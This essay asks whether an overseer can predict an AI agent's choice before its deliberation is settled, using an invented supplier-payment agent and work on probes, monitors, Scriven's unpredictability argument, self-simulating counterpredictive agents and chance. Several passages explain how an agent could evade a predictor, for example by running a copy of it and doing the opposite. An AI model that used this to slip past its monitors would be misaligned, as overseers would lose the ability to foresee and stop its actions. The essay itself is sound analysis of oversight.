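# Can an overseer predict an agent's choice before the agent has finished deliberating?

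## What counts as predicting a choice before it is settled?

Predicting a choice means saying which option an agent will take before the agent takes it. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone could do this reliably for a human, neuroscientists have tried it with brain recordings, and AI researchers now try it with programs that write out their reasoning before they act. This section uses an invented example of the last kind. A company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives with bank details that differ from those on file. The agent can call its payment tool (option A) or write to the supplier to ask for confirmation (option B). It reasons for four minutes while someone in the accounts department watches the reasoning appear on a screen.

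An overseer is a person or program that tries to predict an agent's choice and may act on the prediction. The agent's deliberation is the process, in thought or in generated text, by which it arrives at its choice. Whether the overseer can know the outcome before the deliberation ends depends a good deal on what the overseer can see and what has already happened inside the agent by then.

### What the overseer can see

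The agent runs on a language model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The accountant reads the trace with caution, since it may leave out whatever drove the choice.

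Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. People can't understand them by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property of interest, such as whether the agent will call a tool.

Because the software draws tokens at random, the same invoice can lead to different traces and different choices. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on this fact, treating a single run as one sample from a reasoning model's distribution over many possible traces.

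### Settling, finishing and acting

Suppose the agent spends two minutes wavering over whether to make a payment, then finds an email about the new bank details and checks the sender's address. From minute three onward, it will pay regardless of what else it writes. It spends another minute rechecking the amount, then stops reasoning and makes the payment call a second later.

The question "when did it decide?" could refer to any of three moments here. The first is the settling point, at minute three, after which nothing left in the deliberation would change the choice. The second is the end of the deliberation, at minute four, and the third is the action, just after that. Philosophers who treat deciding as the momentary act of forming an intention would add that this act need not happen at the settling point.

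Experiments on AI models have to distinguish these moments. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that must choose whether to call a tool. They recorded activations just before the first token of reasoning, at points during the reasoning, at its last token, and at the first token after it. Predicting the choice at the last of these positions gives the overseer very little advance notice. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that probes at the end of the reasoning may only pick up what the model has already written in its explanation.

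A choice is settled once it passes its settling point, whether or not the agent has announced it or carried it out. Between minutes three and four, the payment is settled but unannounced, though the trace may still look undecided. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp shift from temporary guesses to a stable answer, after which models often keep hedging and rechecking with almost no effect on the outcome. This "commitment boundary" is the closest equivalent to a settling point in the experimental literature.

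A settled choice can still be stopped, because the definition concerns only what remains of the agent's own deliberation. For example, the accountant can freeze the account at minute three and a half, or send a message that prompts the agent to reconsider.

An overseer who names option A at minute one is predicting the choice, because the agent has not yet settled on it. By minute three and a half the agent has settled, so an overseer who names option A then is reading a choice that already exists, even if it is hard to detect. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for monitors of AI agents, between a choice that is "not yet decided" and one that is "decided but not read". A better monitor may succeed in reading a decided choice that another monitor missed, but when the choice is not yet decided, it can only estimate the odds more accurately.

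The distinction also guards against trivial success. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider a predictor that gets its answer right by waiting until the agent has no time left to react. They object that this deprives prediction of most of its meaning, and they require the predictor to commit to its answer at a stated time, a definite interval before the act. The same rule makes sense for the accountant. A claim to have predicted the payment should include the time of the prediction, and that time should be compared with both the settling point and the payment.

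### The settling point as a probability

Let p(t) be the probability that the agent chooses option A, given everything about the agent at time t. The choice is settled once p(t) stays near 0 or near 1. For the invoice, the values might be as follows.

| Minute | What the agent has just done | p(t), the probability that it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the invoice | 0.6 |
| 1 | Noticed that the bank details have changed | 0.4 |
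| 2 | Found an email announcing the change | 0.7 |
| 3 | Confirmed the sender's address | 0.99 |
| 4 | Rechecked the amount | 0.99 |

The choice is open at minutes zero, one and two, and it settles somewhere between minutes two and three. How close the probability must be to 1 for the choice to count as settled is a convention. For a small invoice 0.95 might be enough, but for an irreversible transfer the accountant may want 0.999. At 0.999, the choice in the table never settles before the agent acts.

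Applying the word "stays" requires less knowledge of the future than it might seem. If p(t) accounts for everything relevant, it can rarely fall far after reaching 0.99. Among runs that reach 0.99, only one in a hundred ends in option B. But if the probability later drops to 0.5 or lower in some of those runs, at least half of them will end in option B. So at most two in a hundred of the runs that reach 0.99 can drop that far.

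Nobody observes p(t) directly, but an overseer can estimate it for a language model, because software can return the model to an earlier point in its text and run it again from there. No experimenter can do this with a person. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did it with GPT-3.5, now an old model. From each token in a finished response, they had the model complete the text many times and tallied the final answers. Sometimes the tally changed abruptly at one token. For example, when the model is asked about the British head of state, writing the current year as 2021 sends the text toward Queen Elizabeth, while writing 2024 sends it toward King Charles.

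The number of reruns limits what such a tally can establish. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses eight final responses from each partial trace, which is enough to show that a choice is open when the responses disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the choice is settled, because if the true probability of option A were 0.9, all eight responses would still be A about 43 percent of the time.

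Interrupting the agent and making it answer at once takes less compute, but it measures what the agent would choose if it had to stop now, which can differ greatly from what it would choose if left alone. At minute one, having just noticed the changed bank details, the agent might answer "ask the supplier" with great confidence if interrupted, yet still have a 0.4 chance of paying if allowed to continue. Scalena and colleagues, who use forced answers of this sort, found confident intermediate guesses that the models later dropped. *VERS* (2026) treats an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agree, but stopping at that point lowers accuracy compared with letting the model continue, so some of those answers were evidently still going to change.

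A probe can predict a choice accurately before the choice is settled. Suppose that the agent starts with a 0.9 chance of paying on half of all invoices and a 0.1 chance on the other half. A probe that only tells the two kinds of invoice apart will predict the right option 90% of the time before the agent has written a word, even though none of those choices is settled. Finding information in the activations also doesn't show that the agent is using it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes that could recover the carried digits in an addition problem, but altering that information inside the model did not reliably change the answer in the way the arithmetic required.

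### Certain predictions, forecasts and lucky guesses

In the run shown in the table, the agent pays. An overseer who tossed a coin at minute one and predicted payment was right only by luck, because the probability of payment at that moment was 0.4. The best possible prediction at minute one was option B, not paying, which would have been right in six runs out of ten but was wrong in this one.

An overseer who says at minute two that the agent has a 70 percent chance of paying is making a probabilistic forecast. A single run can neither confirm nor refute it, but over many occasions on which the overseer says 70 percent, the agent should pay in about seven out of ten. An overseer who predicts with certainty says that the agent will pay and that no error is possible. This is justified only if p(t) is exactly 1 and the overseer has the information that makes it so. Even at minute three the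 accountant does not meet these conditions, although 0.99 works just as well for most purposes.

### What the agent's state fixes and what the overseer knows

So far the agent's choice has been a matter of chance until late in its deliberation, but it could instead be determined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) roughly defines determinism as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. A choice is therefore determined if the complete earlier state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one option, and chancy if they fix only the probability of each option.

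Neither definition mentions anyone's knowledge. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Determinism* points out that our alarm at being determined does not depend on whether any demon or god can, or cares to, predict what we do. The overseer's position needs a separate term. A choice is underdetermined if the overseer's information does not fix it, whether or not the process itself is chancy.

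The invoice agent's choice can already be determined when the accountant cannot yet predict it. Software usually draws its "random" tokens by calculation from a starting number, the seed. Someone with the model, the text, the seed and an exact copy of the computing set-up could run the agent ahead of time and obtain its choice. The accountant sees only the trace and cannot do this. At minute one, the trace is consistent with more than one choice, even if the machine's next thousand steps can go only one way.

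This creates a problem for the definition by probability. The values in the table treat the token draws as chance and leave out the seed. If the seed is included, p(t) equals 1 from the start, which wrongly places the settling point before the first word of reasoning. A person halfway through a long multiplication has not reached the answer, even though only one answer is correct. For determined choices it is better to use the plain definition and ask whether the choice would stay the same if someone cut short or redirected the remaining deliberation. At minute one it might well change, since the agent has not yet found the email, but at minute three and a half it would stay the same.

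It also matters whether the predictor is inside or outside the agent's world. Rummens and Cuypers describe a deterministic universe as one in which a law-like function maps the complete state at one time to exactly one state at any later time. An external predictor, outside the universe, could use that function and the complete starting state to calculate everything that follows. An embedded predictor is part of the same world as the agent and can affect it. The accountant is embedded, and so is any monitoring program. Some of an embedded predictor's problems come from missing information, for example because its measurements have finite precision. Others may remain even with perfect information, because the prediction is itself an event in the world and the agent may learn of it.

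Chance also limits prediction. Kittle (2014), in *Vihvelin and Fischer on 'pre-decisional' intervention*, discusses a story in which a man foresees with perfect accuracy how a genuinely random coin toss will land. The story may be coherent, but his knowledge cannot come from the state of the world before the toss, which by hypothesis fixes only even odds. An overseer who has to work from evidence will not be able to predict chance outcomes that accurately.

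### Why an overseer wants to know

One reason is to step in before harm is done. If the accountant can block a payment within a second, reading the settled choice at minute three and a half is enough, and there is no need to predict anything that is still open. If the agent acted the instant its choice settled, that option would vanish and only a forecast of an open choice would leave time. Forecasts have a price, however. An accountant who halts every run that reaches 0.7 will, in three out of ten of them, stop an agent that was going to ask the supplier anyway. (How sure an overseer who waits to intervene must be is a question with its own philosophical literature, which Kittle's paper belongs to.)

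The other reason is to judge the agent. Jia and colleagues consider both reasons, asking what a monitor can catch before a harmful call executes and how far a single run can be trusted as a measure of the agent. A second payment agent might have a 0.99 probability of paying such invoices from the first word. Both agents pay this invoice, and their records look alike. If each were run a hundred times from the start, the first would pay about sixty times and the second about ninety-nine. A company choosing between them needs those figures more than the outcome of a single run. If the accountant halted the first agent at minute two, the company could judge it only by an unfinished deliberation that had a 0.7 chance of ending in payment.

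## If a choice is determined, can an overseer always predict it?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows, at one moment, every force in nature and the position of everything in it. If this intellect could also do the calculations, he wrote, nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. Philosophers call it Laplace's demon, and it ought to be able to predict any determined choice.

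An external predictor could do this, but the accountant who watches the invoice agent is an embedded predictor. Suppose the agent runs from a fixed seed, so its choices are determined, and is counterpredictive, meaning that it does the opposite of any prediction it learns of. It writes to the supplier if the accountant tells it that it will pay, and pays if told that it will write. Even if the accountant knows everything about the agent, any prediction they give it about this choice will be false.

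### Keeping the prediction secret

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that withholding a prediction from the agent does not always help, because a well-informed agent can work out the prediction without hearing it.

He assumes that the agent has all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. He also assumes that the agent cares more about escaping prediction than about which option it gets. For example, if the agent values paying two points more than asking the supplier, it must value escaping prediction at more than two points.

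Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the agent will pay. The agent can draw the same conclusion, so it knows what the predictor expects and asks the supplier instead. This contradicts the supposition, so the predictor's information either contains an error or does not imply any particular choice. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." A pollster who is afraid of influencing an election can still make a forecast and keep it secret, but this predictor cannot derive a correct forecast from its information, even in secret.

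An onlooker can easily predict an agent that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, unless the agent takes the onlooker into account too. Scriven argues that it can, as long as it still has an option that nobody expects. An agent with n options can defeat at most n − 1 predictors in this way. The invoice agent has only two options, so if two accountants name different ones, one of them will be right, although neither has good grounds for the prediction.

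Scriven concluded that determinism does not make everything predictable, and he applied this conclusion to computers as well as to people. He did not conclude that determinism is false. Something causes the agent's choice, and an investigator could discover the cause afterwards.

Scriven's proof works only if the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it was too slow, and if the agent doesn't finish, it never finds out which choice to avoid. But each must allow for whatever the other calculates. In the simplest case, each needs to take at least one more step than the other, which is impossible.

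Without the premise, the outcome depends on how much computing each side can do. If the predictor finishes and the agent does not, the prediction succeeds. If the predictor does not finish, it has to guess. For any predictor, there is a possible agent that would escape it, and for any agent, there is a possible predictor that would predict it. Scriven needed the stronger claim that a single agent could escape every possible predictor.

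Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with unlimited computing power. Such an agent would defeat any predictor with limited power. But if agents can have unlimited power, so can predictors, and two such opponents could calculate forever without producing a prediction or a choice.

This is a good reply when the prediction is kept secret. It replaces an absolute limit with one that depends on how the overseer's computing power compares with the agent's, and the overseer may have enough. It doesn't help an overseer who has to tell the agent the prediction, because the agent then doesn't need to calculate it.

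### Announcing yes or no

Suppose an overseer has a box with a lamp and two buttons, marked "yes" and "no". At one minute to noon, the overseer must press one of them to predict whether the lamp will be lit at noon. The "yes" button breaks the circuit and the "no" button closes it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a similar device with a red and a green light, and notes that deterministic physics doesn't prevent anyone from building one on a tabletop.

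| The overseer announces | The lamp at noon | Was the announcement correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, it will be lit | Dark | No |
| No, it will be dark | Lit | No |

Both possible announcements are wrong, even though the most complicated part of the device is a switch. Learning more about the device does not help, because a complete wiring diagram would only let an overseer fill in the same table.

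Rummens and Cuypers write the problem as an equation, where P is the announcement and A is the outcome. The overseer must make P equal to A, but the device makes A equal to not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

They then suppose that an overseer who cannot find a correct answer gives a default one, which in this example could be "no". Anyone who knows about the default, including the overseer, can work out that the lamp will be lit. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the overseer can store this correct prediction in memory. But revealing the prediction would make it false. So the lamp's state at noon is both determined and known in advance, even though the overseer can't correctly announce it.

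Only some devices that receive a prediction cause this trouble. A lamp can respond to the two buttons in four ways. It can stay lit regardless, stay dark regardless, do what the pressed button predicts, or do the opposite. If the lamp ignores the buttons, one prediction is correct. If it does what the button predicts, both are correct, and if it does the opposite, neither is. Rummens and Cuypers expect most cases in which the outcome depends on the prediction to have no solution, but they offer no general theory, and this small count does not support them, because only one of the two lamps that respond to the buttons rules out a correct prediction.

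Often the prediction has no noticeable effect on the outcome. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of an astronomer who calculates where Jupiter will be. The calculation is a physical event and exerts a tiny pull on the planet, but the astronomer can ignore that effect.

### What the paradox says about determinism

Philosophers disagree about why the overseer fails. Rummens and Cuypers think the reason is the difference between an external predictor and an embedded one. The laws and the initial state already determine both the announcement P and the outcome A. An external predictor observes this and can always set its own separate prediction equal to A. An embedded predictor has to make P itself equal to A, but the laws and the initial state leave no freedom to adjust either. P and A may happen to agree, but nothing guarantees that they will.

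This also shows where Scriven went too far. The complete information about a deterministic world does imply what the counterpredictive agent will do, even if nobody inside that world can draw the conclusion without changing the result. Rummens and Cuypers think the difference between Scriven's secret version and the announced one matters little. They also dismiss computing speed as a side issue, because they require the predictor to commit at a fixed time and the agent to learn the prediction. But this answers Lewis and Richardson only for announced predictions. An agent that isn't told the prediction has to calculate it itself, so its speed matters a great deal.

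Ismael asks instead whether an embedded predictor could have the information that Laplace's demon needs. In Newton's physics, a list of everything that has happened so far does not imply what happens next unless we also know that the list is complete, since something left off it might interfere. No amount of observation can establish that nothing is missing. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so there can always be influences on their way that no observer here could have detected yet. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, illustrate this with a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and deadly radiation is heading for Earth. The sky still looks normal because the radiation arrives with the first light that could have warned of it.

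An overseer does lack information about distant events, but this would only occasionally make it wrong about a tabletop device, for example when something unforeseen destroys the device. That doesn't explain why the overseer is wrong about the defiant lamp every time. The second part of Ismael's explanation fits the lamp much better. Every route from the past to the lamp's state at noon passes through the announcement, so the overseer's own activity interferes with what it is trying to predict.

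Dorst raises a similar objection in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. An overseer who cannot know the complete state of the world might still guess it correctly. If the overseer then calculated the lamp's state from correct guesses about the world and the laws, and announced the result, the prediction should be right, yet the lamp's state would still contradict it. Imprecise measurement doesn't explain the failure either, because one can build the device so that small errors make no difference, for instance with a lever that works anywhere within a certain range.

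Dorst's own solution relies on the view of laws he favours, known as Humeanism after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. The overseer's false announcement is one of the events to be summarised. What the overseer took to be the laws led to a false prediction, so it cannot have been a correct summary. Dorst acknowledges that this works only if the future does not exist yet, since otherwise the full summary would already exist and the overseer could guess it. That view of time is controversial and hard to reconcile with relativity.

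We can explain the lamp without accepting this much. Dorst imagines a stone tablet on which God has written everything that will ever happen. Someone reads on it which colour a counterpredictive device will show, and announces that colour. Since the device will then show the other colour, Dorst concludes that the reader must have misread the tablet, however carefully they checked. But a complete tablet would also list the announcement. It might say that the reader announces red and the device shows green. Someone could read this correctly, know the outcome, and still announce red for whatever reason. They could not, however, succeed in announcing the colour that the tablet says the device will show.

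In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) argue that one can resolve the paradox without denying that there could be a "natural oracle", Ismael's term for an embedded system that can predict all future events. Dorst takes their point to be that a logical impossibility needs no further explanation. He agrees that none is required, but he would still prefer to have one, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He compares the paradox to the old question of what happens when an unstoppable force meets an immovable object. One learns more by asking why this cannot happen, and finding that there is no greatest possible force, than by just saying that it cannot.

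At the other extreme, Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, uses the paradox to argue against what she calls scientific determinism, on the grounds that even a fully deterministic agent cannot predict its own future states. The sceptics have the stronger case about determinism itself, because the lamp is a deterministic device that works exactly as its maker intended. It is a counterexample only to the further claim that some predictor inside the world could announce every outcome correctly, whatever devices received its announcements. The lamp's behaviour does not show that an agent is free either. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a machine without a soul can be counterpredictive, while a person who freely helps a neighbour mend a shed may be doing what everyone predicted.

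### Announcing a probability

An overseer who cannot truthfully announce yes or no may still be able to announce a probability. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast even though the forecast changes how people vote. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published a similar result about social predictions that year.

Suppose the pollster announces that a share p of voters will support a candidate, and that after hearing this a share f(p) actually does. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, it must have at least one fixed point. At p = 0 the actual share cannot be lower than the announced one, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive.

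The same method works for an agent that resists predictions only moderately. Suppose the invoice agent pays with probability 0.9 − 0.8p when the accountant tells it that it will pay with probability p. It then pays nine times in ten if the accountant announces 0, and one time in ten if the accountant announces 1. The announcement is correct when it equals the probability that the agent pays after hearing it, so p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which gives p = 0.5.

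The accountant could also find this value by trial and error. Announcing 0.9 leads to a true probability of 0.18, announcing 0.18 leads to 0.756, and announcing 0.756 leads to about 0.295. The numbers alternate between above and below 0.5, but each is closer to it than the one before.

Simon's result can hold even when every choice is determined, because it is about the share of a group that makes a choice. A single determined choice has no probability between 0 and 1 once everything is taken into account, but the share can lie anywhere in that range. Suppose the accountant announces to 1,000 payment agents that a share p of them will pay. One hundred always pay, 100 never pay, and each of the other 800 pays only if p is below its own threshold. If these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that pays is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − p), or 0.9 − 0.8p. This equals p when p is 0.5, so the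 accountant can correctly announce that half of them will pay, although no agent is acting by chance.

This kind of accuracy may not be very useful. Suppose the agent pays nine times in ten when the overseer announces nothing. An overseer who silently predicts payment will then usually be right. An overseer who announces 0.5 gives the correct probability, but the announcement has made the choice as hard to predict as a coin toss.

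An agent whose probability of acting jumps in response to a prediction can defeat even this method. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a rebel called Bob. If someone gives a probability of 0.5 or more that Bob will do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. Announcing 0.5 makes the true probability 0, and announcing 0.49 makes it 1. No announcement is correct, because Bob's probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between. The jump has to be perfectly sharp. If the probability fell at a constant rate from 1 to 0 as the announcement rose from 0.49 to 0.51, announcing 0.5 would be correct.

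Scriven thought that real elections could contain jumps of this kind, because the predicted winner changes at 50 percent. Suppose that 52 percent of voters favour a candidate, but that support will fall to 47 percent if a poll predicts a win. A poll that predicts a win will then be wrong, and so will a poll that predicts a loss or a tie, because the candidate will keep the 52 percent and win. If support would fall only to 51 percent, the pollster could correctly announce 51 percent.

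Scriven added that Simon's pollster succeeds only by knowing how the voters would have voted without the poll and how they will respond to it, neither of which the voters know. A single voter with enough money to commission the same research could upset the forecast. Scriven also claimed that a counterpredictive agent can falsify predictions about its long-run behaviour as easily as predictions about a single choice. If the predictor says the agent will choose an option r percent of the time, the agent can choose it 100 − r percent of the time. But this fails when r is 50, since the agent then does exactly what the predictor said. To falsify every such prediction, the agent would need a jump like Bob's.

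### Agents that run the predictor on themselves

A counterpredictive agent does not need to be told the prediction if it has its own copy of the predictor. Suppose a company buys a program, F, that is supposed to predict any AI agent's choice from the agent's code and a description of the situation. F outputs either "pay" or "ask". A programmer then writes an agent, D, that runs F on D's own code and the current invoice and does the opposite, asking the supplier if F outputs "pay" and paying if F outputs "ask". So F is either wrong about D or never gives an answer.

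Askell breaks this argument into three assumptions that cannot all be true: one process predicts every process accurately; another process, D, always does something other than the predicted action; and someone can run the two together. Faced with stories about people who travel back in time to kill their own grandfather, most philosophers reject the equivalent of the second assumption and conclude that the killer would fail. But D is easy to write, so here it makes more sense to give up the perfect predictor.

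Askell argues that deliberation limits prediction. If an agent is free to choose, an overseer cannot always predict its choice, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent uses no randomness. She doubts that this should worry us much, because the failures occur where the prediction itself affects the choice. Her example supports this view, since the machine that tries to predict Bob is 99 percent accurate when he does not see its predictions, and her argument does not change that figure.

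F might also never answer, in which case D waits forever and never chooses. No program can reliably warn of this, because in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. This question is known as the halting problem, and Turing's proof has the same structure as the story of D. Given any program meant to answer the question, one can write a second program that uses the first to check whether the second will itself stop. If the answer is yes, the second program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops at once.

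The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this to decisions in 2012. As Ismael summarises his argument, no general technique can determine whether a deliberating agent will reach a decision, and predicting the decision is generally at least as complex as simulating the deliberation.

Most real agents have a deadline, so an overseer doesn't have to wait forever. If the invoice agent has four minutes, an overseer can find out whether it decides in time by running it for four minutes. But any method that works for every agent must sometimes do roughly as much computing as the agent does. Suppose F needed only one minute to predict any agent that deliberates for up to four minutes on the same kind of computer. Then D could use its first minute to run F on itself and the other three to do the opposite of what F predicted, so no such F can exist. The time hierarchy theorem is a precise version of this result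 that allows for the extra work of running one program inside another.

Ismael thinks Lloyd's argument includes an unnecessary step. Even if people could quickly calculate their own decisions, they could treat the result as one more piece of information and still act against it. This is right about self-prediction and about predictions announced to the person, but it doesn't apply to an overseer who keeps the prediction private. For that overseer, the main obstacle may be the amount of computation required.

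In a 2021 paper on the paradox, Victor Gijsbers traced all versions of it to undecidability, the kind of limit Turing discovered. Rummens replied that some versions are fully decidable. The lamp is one, because a table with two rows covers every case. He accepts that Gijsbers's own example is technically correct but considers it too artificial to tell us much about people. Rummens seems to be right that undecidability is not the common root. Turing's program, D and the lamp all reverse a prediction about themselves, but the lamp does it without computing anything.

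An agent that tries to predict itself completely runs into a further difficulty. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller point out that it would need a full model of itself. Adding the model makes the agent larger, so the model must grow to include the addition, and so on without end. They conclude that a finite machine can predict itself in full detail only by running. Something similar happens if an agent simulates a predictor that is simulating the agent. Each simulation contains another, and unless one side settles for an approximation or has enough extra computing power to finish first, neither gets an answer. (Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent facing a predictor that has already forecast its choice, raises the question of what such an agent should do.)

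### What the overseer can still do

These theorems show that every predictor gets some agent wrong, but their example is an agent built around that predictor. They don't show that any particular agent is hard to predict. A programmer can often prove that a given program will stop, even though no method works for all programs. Scriven himself agreed that compulsive people and rationally benevolent people can be predictable even when they know the prediction. If the invoice agent has a firm rule against paying into unconfirmed accounts, and no interest in surprising anyone, the accountant can predict its choice by reading the rule.

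An approximate prediction may also require much less than a full simulation. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Pippa, who is deliberating about whether to leave her job in Michigan for one in Hong Kong. Her friend Janet is sure she will stay, which has no effect on Pippa's deliberation as long as Janet keeps it to herself. Pippa can make the same prediction about herself during a tea break, then go back to deliberating and decide to stay. She bases this prediction on what she knows about her own character, and it does not influence how she weighs the two jobs.

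If a hostile agent wants to escape prediction, an overseer can rely on secrecy and superior computing power. D can defeat F only because it has a copy of F and enough time to run it. Suppose the overseer's predictor simulates the agent's entire deliberation on a computer ten times as fast as the agent's. The overseer then has the result of a four-minute deliberation in 24 seconds. The agent would need at least four minutes to repeat that simulation on its own computer, which leaves it no time to react. According to Lewis and Richardson, the predictor wins in this situation.

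Predictions are harder to keep secret when the overseer acts on them. Scriven noted that a predictor's actions tend to reveal what it knows, and that the agent can then improve its guesses or start choosing at random. He advised a predictor with good secret information to save it for an occasion when there is much to gain. Rummens likewise warns that any dealings with the agent may give the prediction away. The accountant can reduce this risk by freezing the account only after the choice is settled, when the agent can no longer use the freeze in making that choice. The agent may still learn from the freeze and handle the next invoice differently.

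With an AI agent, the overseer can also run a copy of the program ahead of the original, with the same seed and inputs. On a computer twice as fast, the copy finishes the four-minute deliberation in two minutes. At that point the original has just found the email about the new bank details and will not reach its settling point for another minute. The overseer therefore knows what the original will choose while the choice is still open. This is consistent with Lloyd's claim, because the copy goes through every step of the deliberation, only faster.

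The copy is a reliable guide only if the overseer knows in advance what the original will encounter. If the original gets a phone call from the supplier at minute three, or checks a web page that has changed since the copy read it, the two may choose differently. Messages from the overseer can also make a difference. If the accountant intends to tell the original what the copy chose, the copy must receive the same message before it has chosen anything. If the agent is counterpredictive, any such message given to both will turn out to be false.

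## If a choice is not determined, how well can it be forecast?

Running a copy of the invoice agent ahead of the original predicts the original's choice only because both use the same seed. Suppose the company replaces the seed with a device that takes each random number from the decay of a radioactive atom. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in the earlier state of the world fixes when an atom will decay, so the agent's choice now depends on chance. The copy and the original will often choose differently. Before the choice is settled, the accountant can learn at most how probable each option is.

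### Matching belief to chance

The philosopher David Lewis, who with Richardson had answered Scriven in 1966, later explained what it means to know a chance. His *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) distinguishes chance from credence and frequency. Chance is a feature of the world. An atom has a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes. Credence is a person's degree of belief, and frequency is how often something happens in a series of cases.

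Lewis's Principal Principle links chance to credence. Someone who is sure that an outcome has chance x should believe in it to degree x. In symbols, C(A | X and E) = x, where C is a reasonable person's credence before any evidence, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E is any further evidence that is "admissible" at t.

He introduces the idea with a coin. If you are sure that the next toss has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 50 percent, even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. That record might reasonably make you doubt that the coin is fair, but if you remain sure of the chance, it gives you no other reason to expect heads. If you are unsure of the chance, your credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. Someone with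 credence 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 0.22 that it is 35 percent and 0.51 that it is 80 percent should have credence 0.62 in heads.

The exception is evidence about the outcome itself. If the toss is over and a fairly reliable witness reports heads, your credence in heads should be close to 100 percent, although the chance just before the toss was 50 percent. Loewer describes such inadmissible evidence as information about the outcome "over and above" information about its chance. The man in Kittle's story who foresees a random coin toss would have such evidence.

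Lewis counts nearly everything about the past as admissible, including every detail of the coin and the tosser, however hard it is to discover. So if the agent's chance of paying is 0.7 at minute two, an accountant who knew every activation in the network at that moment should still be only 70 percent confident that the agent will pay.

Lewis saw a difficulty for philosophers who, like him, hoped that chances are nothing more than patterns in what actually happens. Suppose that a coin's chance of heads is 50 percent because about half of all tosses land heads. There is then a tiny chance that every future toss will land heads, but if that happened, the overall pattern would no longer make the chance 50 percent. Someone certain that the chance is 50 percent must therefore rule out a future to which that chance gives a positive probability. *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* treats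 this "undermining" problem as a failure of the original principle. The problem makes little difference to an overseer's forecast of a single choice, because one choice hardly affects so large a pattern.

### The best possible record

Suppose an agent has a 0.7 chance of paying each invoice in a long series. An overseer who always predicts payment will be right about 70 percent of the time, and no overseer without inadmissible evidence can do better in the long run. An overseer who imitates the agent by predicting payment at random for 70 percent of the invoices will be right only about 58 percent of the time, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

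Over a few predictions, luck can raise an overseer's accuracy above this limit. Over ten invoices, the overseer who always predicts payment has a 38 percent chance of getting at least eight right. Over 1,000 invoices, the chance of getting at least 750 right is below one in a thousand. Lewis derives from his principle the general result that, in a long series of independent trials with the same chance, the frequency will very probably, though not certainly, be close to the chance.

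An overseer who states probabilities needs a different measure from the share of correct guesses. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is now called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. If the chance of payment is 0.7 and the overseer forecasts q, the expected score is

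0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

Forecasting 0.7 gives the lowest value, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 0.5 and 0.30 for forecasting 1. The overseer therefore gains nothing by giving a more certain forecast than the evidence allows.

Not every measure has this property. If the score were the plain gap instead of its square, an overseer who honestly forecast 0.7 would expect a score of 0.42, while one who claimed to be certain of payment would expect 0.30, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. *Reliability, sufficiency, and the decomposition of proper scores* (Bröcker, 2009) defines a scoring rule as strictly proper if the expected score is best when the forecast matches the true probabilities, and only then. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave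 to what happened, so an overseer who gives an option probability 1 and turns out to be wrong receives an infinite penalty.

### Calibration and information

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. This is easier than it sounds. Suppose that of 1,000 invoices, 600 are routine and the agent has a 0.9 chance of paying each one. The other 400 have changed bank details, and the agent has a 0.4 chance of paying each one. It will pay about 700 in all. An overseer who can't tell the two kinds apart and gives each invoice a 0.7 chance of being paid is calibrated, but can't identify which invoices the agent is less likely to pay.

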